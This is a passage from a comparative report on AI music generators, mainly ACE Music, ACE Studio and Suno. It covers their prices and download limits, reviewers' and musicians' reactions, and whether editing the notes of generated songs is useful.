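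The ACE Music prices come from 量子位's November test. Suno's paid prices and monthly credits come from Music Business Worldwide's August article, *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Its free allowance comes from Suno's *Start making music for free*. The credit allowances predate v6, so Suno may have changed them. The song totals assume 10 credits for two songs, and edits use credits from the same allowance.

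ACE Music Creator and Suno Pro cost almost the same and let subscribers make the same number of songs. The main difference is that a Pro subscriber can download only one in 25 of the songs they can make, while 量子位 doesn't mention a separate download limit for Creator.

Suno announced its download limits on 10 August 2026 and applied them from 3 September, including to songs that users had already made. According to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), the limits should make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". Users can buy extra downloads, but the announcement doesn't give a price.

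A song counts as one download even if the user also downloads its stems or downloads it again in another format. Unused downloads don't carry over to the next month. Suno doesn't say whether an edited version counts as a new song, but it probably does, because the edit leaves the original in the library. A Pro subscriber who downloads ten attempts at fixing a chorus could therefore use half the month's allowance. It's better to compare the attempts on Suno's website, where listening is unlimited, and download only the best one.

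Premier subscribers can avoid the limit by exporting from Studio. They may still run short of credits, because Suno's pages on Studio 2.0 don't state how many each generation uses, as Dubspot points out.

Suno grants commercial rights to any song that a user downloads while on a paid plan. That seems to include songs made earlier on the free plan, but Suno's older plans page listed rights only for "new songs made". Anyone who wants to release an older song should check the current terms first. After cancelling, users keep their library but return to the free download limit, so they should download any stems they need before the subscription ends.

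ACE Studio shows a monthly price but bills for the whole year, according to RouteNote. The Artist plan costs $198.96 a year and Artist Pro costs $264. Users can cancel within seven days, but there are no partial refunds after that. Subscribers who stay for two years, which costs about $398 on the Artist plan, keep the software permanently.

Users can also buy a lifetime licence directly. According to Plugin Boutique, an online music software shop, the licence includes monthly AI credits for only two years. After that, users need a subscription to keep receiving them.

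Using both ACE products costs about $294 a year for Creator and Artist combined, and Suno Premier costs $288 when billed yearly. Price therefore makes little difference to anyone choosing between the full sets of tools.

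## What have musicians, producers and reviewers said?

Published reactions to ACE Music v1 are mostly about how its songs sound. Nobody seems to have published an account of exporting MIDI from it or editing individual notes in its songs, so the most useful reactions to note editing come from reviews of ACE Studio. Journalists were mildly positive about Suno's MIDI tools, but few working producers have reviewed them, and some musicians object to Suno regardless of what its tools can do.

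### The sound of ACE Music v1

量子位's tester tried ACE Music v1 as an ordinary user without musical training and found its vocals better than expected. The tester also requested three unusual styles, African instrumental music, psychedelic space rock and a sacred choir, and liked all the results. The space rock reminded the tester of early Pink Floyd. A fan of one of these genres might notice missing details that a casual listener would not.

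The same article compares ACE Music v1 with Suno v6 on three prompts, for K-pop, roots reggae and math rock (rock with frequent changes of metre). The writer preferred ACE's singing, especially in the K-pop song, where the female voice was clear and the diction and breathing were smooth. To the writer, Suno's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. Even so, the writer agonised over the choice several times.

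Readers heard the songs without labels, but the writer prepared the quiz and presumably knew which program made each one. One listener and three prompts are far too few to establish which program produces better vocals. The comparison is more useful for describing what a listener might like about ACE's voices.

The tester was less impressed by ACE's singing in Chinese. A rap with dense lyrics came out clearly and had a catchy hook, but the tester concluded that Chinese songs had more room for improvement than those in foreign languages. The article attributes this to a shortage of good singing recordings, the difficulty of matching lyrics to sound, and the tones of Chinese, in which pitch helps tell words apart.

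Part of that gap may exist because the tester speaks Chinese and, as they conceded, would find faults in some of the foreign songs harder to notice. An English speaker might be more critical of the English songs. The tester also praised the voice in a Hong Kong-style song, but it was a demonstration from ACE, which would naturally have chosen a good example.

A DoNews columnist was enthusiastic about ACE's first place in the blind ranking but didn't describe any of its songs. The columnist denied that luck explained the result and later conceded that chance played some part.

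### Has anyone edited an ACE Music song's notes?

量子位's tester used custom mode, which has the melody and chord controls, but had an AI assistant write the lyrics and described the style only roughly. The article doesn't report any use of those controls, which are the closest to note editing, or any export of the score.

Forum posts about ACE can be misleading because users confuse its products. In *ACE-Step v1.5 Free local AI music generator*, harvon (2026) recommended the open model on KVR, a music software forum. The replies soon turned to which website belonged to the original developers. One member pointed to ACE Music's site, another mentioned ACE Studio as "yet another layer of confusion", and a third already owned a permanent ACE Studio licence. Someone searching for "ACE" and "MIDI" could easily mistake a comment about one product for a comment about another.

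One member in the thread liked ACE-Step for starting ideas but would "need more control" before considering it for their own productions. They didn't say whether they meant control over notes, and ACE-Step 1.5 doesn't produce notes that a user can edit. ACE Music v1 may or may not give them the control they want.

### ACE Studio's reviewers liked the control

The most detailed comments on note editing in an ACE product come from reviews in two music magazines, Sound On Sound and Mixdown. Both appeared months before the reports on ACE Music v1 and cover singing and instrumental parts that the user supplies as notes.

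In Sound On Sound, Walden found the singing easy to produce and good enough for vocal hooks, backing vocals and harmonies. He would also use it in demos to show a real singer how the song should go. In his view, whether it could serve as the lead vocal on a released song depended on the song and its purpose.

Walden was more excited by the AI instruments, which he considered the most intriguing addition in version 2. ACE built them from recordings of real players, and the software uses those players' habits to make a MIDI part more expressive. He got "very usable performances" from the strings and brass, and expected makers of conventional virtual instruments to try the same approach.

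He was less impressed by the features that generate music from a prompt. Whole songs sounded fairly generic, and their quality varied by genre. Add A Layer, which generates a new part for an existing project, at first seemed to ignore the music already there. An update that arrived as he was finishing the review improved it considerably, although it still produced occasional oddities. Music Enhancer, which is supposed to remake a passage in another style, often failed with an error message.

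Walden therefore prefers the parts of ACE Studio where the user controls the notes, and he would buy it mainly for the vocal synthesis. Better generated songs might have changed his mind about the prompt features, so his preference isn't quite a judgement on note editing itself.

Sean Conran's review of ACE Studio 2.0 for Mixdown, an Australian music magazine, is more favorable. Conran plays acoustic guitar and works with a MIDI controller. He understands why musicians who have spent years training their ears might distrust a synthetic singer. Ten minutes after starting, he had a vocal line with inflections he liked. He thought careful use of the expression controls could hide that the voice was synthetic.

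His best example of note-level control is splitting a long violin note, which makes the virtual violinist change bow direction at the split, as a real player might. The listener hears a new stroke at the same pitch. An arranger can therefore shape the phrasing by editing notes instead of describing it in words.

Conran contrasts this with what he calls the "prompt-and-pray model" of most generators. He doesn't enjoy making a whole track in five seconds and then discovering that the vocals don't suit it. He values ACE Studio because it preserves his intention at each step. He names few faults apart from rendering times that vary with the user's connection and hardware, but he warns that the program assumes some experience with a DAW.

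That control takes time. For the audio examples in Sound On Sound's *ACE Studio*, a review of the earlier version, the reviewer spent about 60 minutes on each vocal, with more time spent working through the performance than choosing a voice and entering the lyrics. Conran spent ten minutes on a single line in a newer version, so comparing the two times doesn't show how much faster the software has become.

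ACE Music makes two songs in under a minute, so a user whose plan allowed it could generate more than 100 songs in the hour that one carefully edited vocal took. One of them might have exactly the right melody, but the user would have to listen to them to find out. Someone who needs a pleasant song for a video may prefer generating many songs to spending an hour editing one, but a producer with a fixed melody has much less reason to.

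The arranger behind Arranger For Hire found that ACE Studio moves to the next syllable with the Tab key, where notation programs normally use the space bar. This is a small annoyance, but it matters when someone edits hundreds of notes. ACE's support staff said they might make the key a setting. The arranger otherwise thought entering lyrics could go very quickly, and suggested keeping a printed list of the phoneme symbols nearby.

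### Early reactions to Suno Studio

Musicians complained about the first Suno Studio partly because it had no MIDI tracks. Jarkko Sakkinen, who tried it, called its DAW functions "complete garbage" compared with free web-based rivals such as BandLab. He thought it might suit someone making a novelty song for a wedding, but not someone who could compose and arrange. He also thought AI could have been useful for helping with MIDI edits, which Studio didn't support at the time.

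TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* was more favourable. Its writer, a journalist experimenting with pop songs, recognised features from the DAWs GarageBand and Pro Tools but found that Studio wasn't yet capable of "deep customization". For instance, a user couldn't ask it to copy a particular player's phrasing. Suno may have intended that limit, since it says Studio should be a collaborator and not a way to rip off artists.

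Whittaker, in *Suno V5 Studio Deep Dive*, summarises a video about the first version by BusyWorksBeats, a working producer and teacher whose credits, according to the article, include work with Drake and Kanye West. Whittaker presents the video as showing both promise and pitfalls. One strength was that users could highlight part of a song and add strings or a guitar without regenerating the rest. The video predates the piano roll, so it doesn't assess Suno's note editing.

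### MIDI in Studio 2.0

Suno says MIDI was the most requested addition to Studio, which suggests that many Studio users wanted it, but the company hasn't published how many people asked. Only Premier subscribers have access to Studio, so its users are a small, keen group whose wishes may not match those of Suno's other customers.

The Verge's *Suno is trying to look more like a real music production tool* treats MIDI as the biggest addition in version 2.0, but also as something any modern DAW must have. Its main complaint is that Studio didn't appear to support third-party plug-ins, which left users with a built-in synth that the writer considered basic. Without plug-in support, the piano roll is much less attractive to the many producers who have spent years collecting instruments they like.

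RouteNote was more interested in using MIDI to guide the audio that Suno generates. It suggests that this could give producers much more control than text prompts, because they can write the melody first and have Suno build on it. However, its article doesn't describe a session in which the generated audio kept to the notes.

Suno itself has made the strongest statement in favour of playing the notes by hand. Phipps writes that text prompts are good for inspiration but "no substitute for playing in a part with a MIDI keyboard". He says the company learned this by watching artists who use its tools for hours at a time. He also says musicians need to hear the change as soon as they turn a knob.

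Studio only partly meets that second standard. A user who moves a note on a synth track hears the new pitch straight away. With a generated guitar or vocal, the user has to wait for new audio, which may differ in other ways too. Phipps doesn't name or quote any of the artists, so it is hard to tell whether they find this good enough.

Other company statements describe similar contact with musicians. Shulman mentions weekly writing camps with artists, producers and songwriters, and Suno said its October improvements to Studio were a response to feedback. That claim is believable because the update included fixes for a timing fault Suno had already acknowledged. But some users may still be unhappy, and company announcements are unlikely to include their views.

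### Suno v6 and its critics

Early praise for v6 focused on editing with words. In *Suno v6*, an article for the music-equipment site Gearnews, Schmahl concludes that the new version gives producers a lot more creative control than earlier prompt-based tools. His favourite feature is sampling, which lets a user isolate a part such as a guitar riff from one moment of a song and build a new beat around it. He doesn't report making any songs himself, so he is judging the features as Suno announced them.

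A commenter on the *suno v6* page of Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, also singled out editing as the useful change. The commenter's examples were changing a chorus, swapping one lyric, lifting a riff and combining two songs. Neither Schmahl nor this commenter mentions correcting a single pitch. They may not have expected a tool that works through written instructions to do that.

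The three readers who replied to Schmahl's article were all hostile. Two objected to the deals between Suno and the record companies. One of them, who said he had been signed to BMG in the early 2000s, asked whether he would have any choice about Suno using his music, although Schmahl says the new artist-based features are opt-in and pay those who take part.

This distrust makes it harder for Suno to win over professionals by offering a piano roll, because better note editing doesn't address objections to how Suno trained its models. MusicRadar's *Suno takes another step into music production with AI step sequencer MILO-1080* describes the company as trying to shed its image as a "slop generator for the musically unskilled" and become a serious tool for musicians.

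Walden and Conran, who reviewed the ACE Studio workstation, raised the same issue and were satisfied. Both report that the singers and players behind its voices and instruments agreed to take part and were paid. Neither reviewer tested ACE Music v1, so their reports don't cover its training data.

### Customer numbers and famous users

硅星人 reported in October 2026 that ACE had 100,000 paying customers and monthly revenue of $2 million. The article doesn't give a source, so these are presumably ACE's own figures. According to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, Suno announced in late February that it had two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue (what its subscriptions would bring in over a year at the current rate).

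| | ACE, October 2026 | Suno, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Revenue per month | $2 million | $25 million |
| Average per customer | $20 | $12.50 |

ACE's average of $20 falls between the monthly prices of the two ACE Studio plans and is about twice the price of ACE Music's Creator plan. So most of these customers were probably paying for ACE Studio, although sales of lifetime licences could also have raised the average. If most were paying for ACE Studio, the figures are modest evidence that musicians will pay to work with notes, but they don't measure demand for editing the notes of a generated song.

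ACE Studio took a while to find those customers. 量子位 reports that its income once fell to a few hundred dollars a day, and that the team responded by visiting trade shows, seeking out producers in North America and rethinking its prices. ACE now takes in $2 million a month, or about $67,000 a day.

硅星人 also lists the film composer Hans Zimmer, the producer Teddy Riley, the DJ Martin Garrix and several Grammy-winning producers as users of ACE's products. It doesn't quote any of them or name a track they made with ACE, so the list is more useful as advertising than as a review. Composers often use software for rough versions that musicians later replace, so these users may not have released anything with an AI voice.

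量子位 adds that ACE-Step, ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark and measures interest among developers more than use by musicians.

### Edit the generated notes, or write them yourself?

Walden makes the best case for note control in generated songs. He wished ACE Studio's generator would supply its vocals as MIDI, so that he could keep the parts of a tune he liked, rewrite the rest and choose another singer. He thought this would connect the two halves of the program in a "genuinely useful way".

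He found the generated tunes generic, which weakens the case for editable notes a little, because a producer gains less from them if most of the tune needs replacing. He was judging the generator he tried in early 2026, and ACE Music v1 may write better melodies.

Sakkinen, by contrast, never converts audio to MIDI, because he can work out the notes of anything he likes by ear. Musicians with that skill don't need software to supply the notes, and may enjoy changing them while playing. For them, a generated song is at most a source of ideas, and Sakkinen didn't think much of Suno's.

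How much time MIDI would save him depends on the part. An eight-bar bass line with four notes per bar has only 32 notes, many of them repeated, and a good player could record it almost as quickly as import it. A lead vocal might have 300 notes, each with a syllable attached. Someone who wants another AI voice to sing it would save a lot of typing if the generator provided both the notes and the syllables, even if they could pick out the whole tune by ear.

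Another Product Hunt commenter recommends taking the best bass line, chord change or melody from a Suno song and rebuilding it with real instruments in a DAW. The commenter considers the result a fully human creation, though that is doubtful if the melody came from Suno. MIDI export is clearly useful for this method, because the user keeps the notes and discards the recording.

Some faults in generated audio don't matter to producers who plan to re-record the song. A producer who plans to hire a singer, for example, won't mind if the generated voice changes between two versions. Being able to change one note while keeping the rest of the performance matters to people who want to release the generated recording itself.

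A shorter version of the argument appears in the KVR thread, where one member asked why any producer would use "a crutch that cripples them" and another asked in reply why a producer shouldn't use a tool that improves their work. Neither gave an example. The member who defended the tool was also the one who wanted more control before using it.

A reader of Schmahl's article, posting as Watercolored, wanted instead to give Suno a finished demo and get back a fuller production with the same structure and no unrequested additions. They called this "a studio assistant, not a new writer/producer that takes over". The musician would write the notes, and the AI would only perform and arrange them.

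Suno's option to start a song from a MIDI file comes close to that, since the user can ask it to play the notes exactly as written. But Suno could play every note correctly and still add an introduction, a counter-melody or a second chorus that the musician didn't want.
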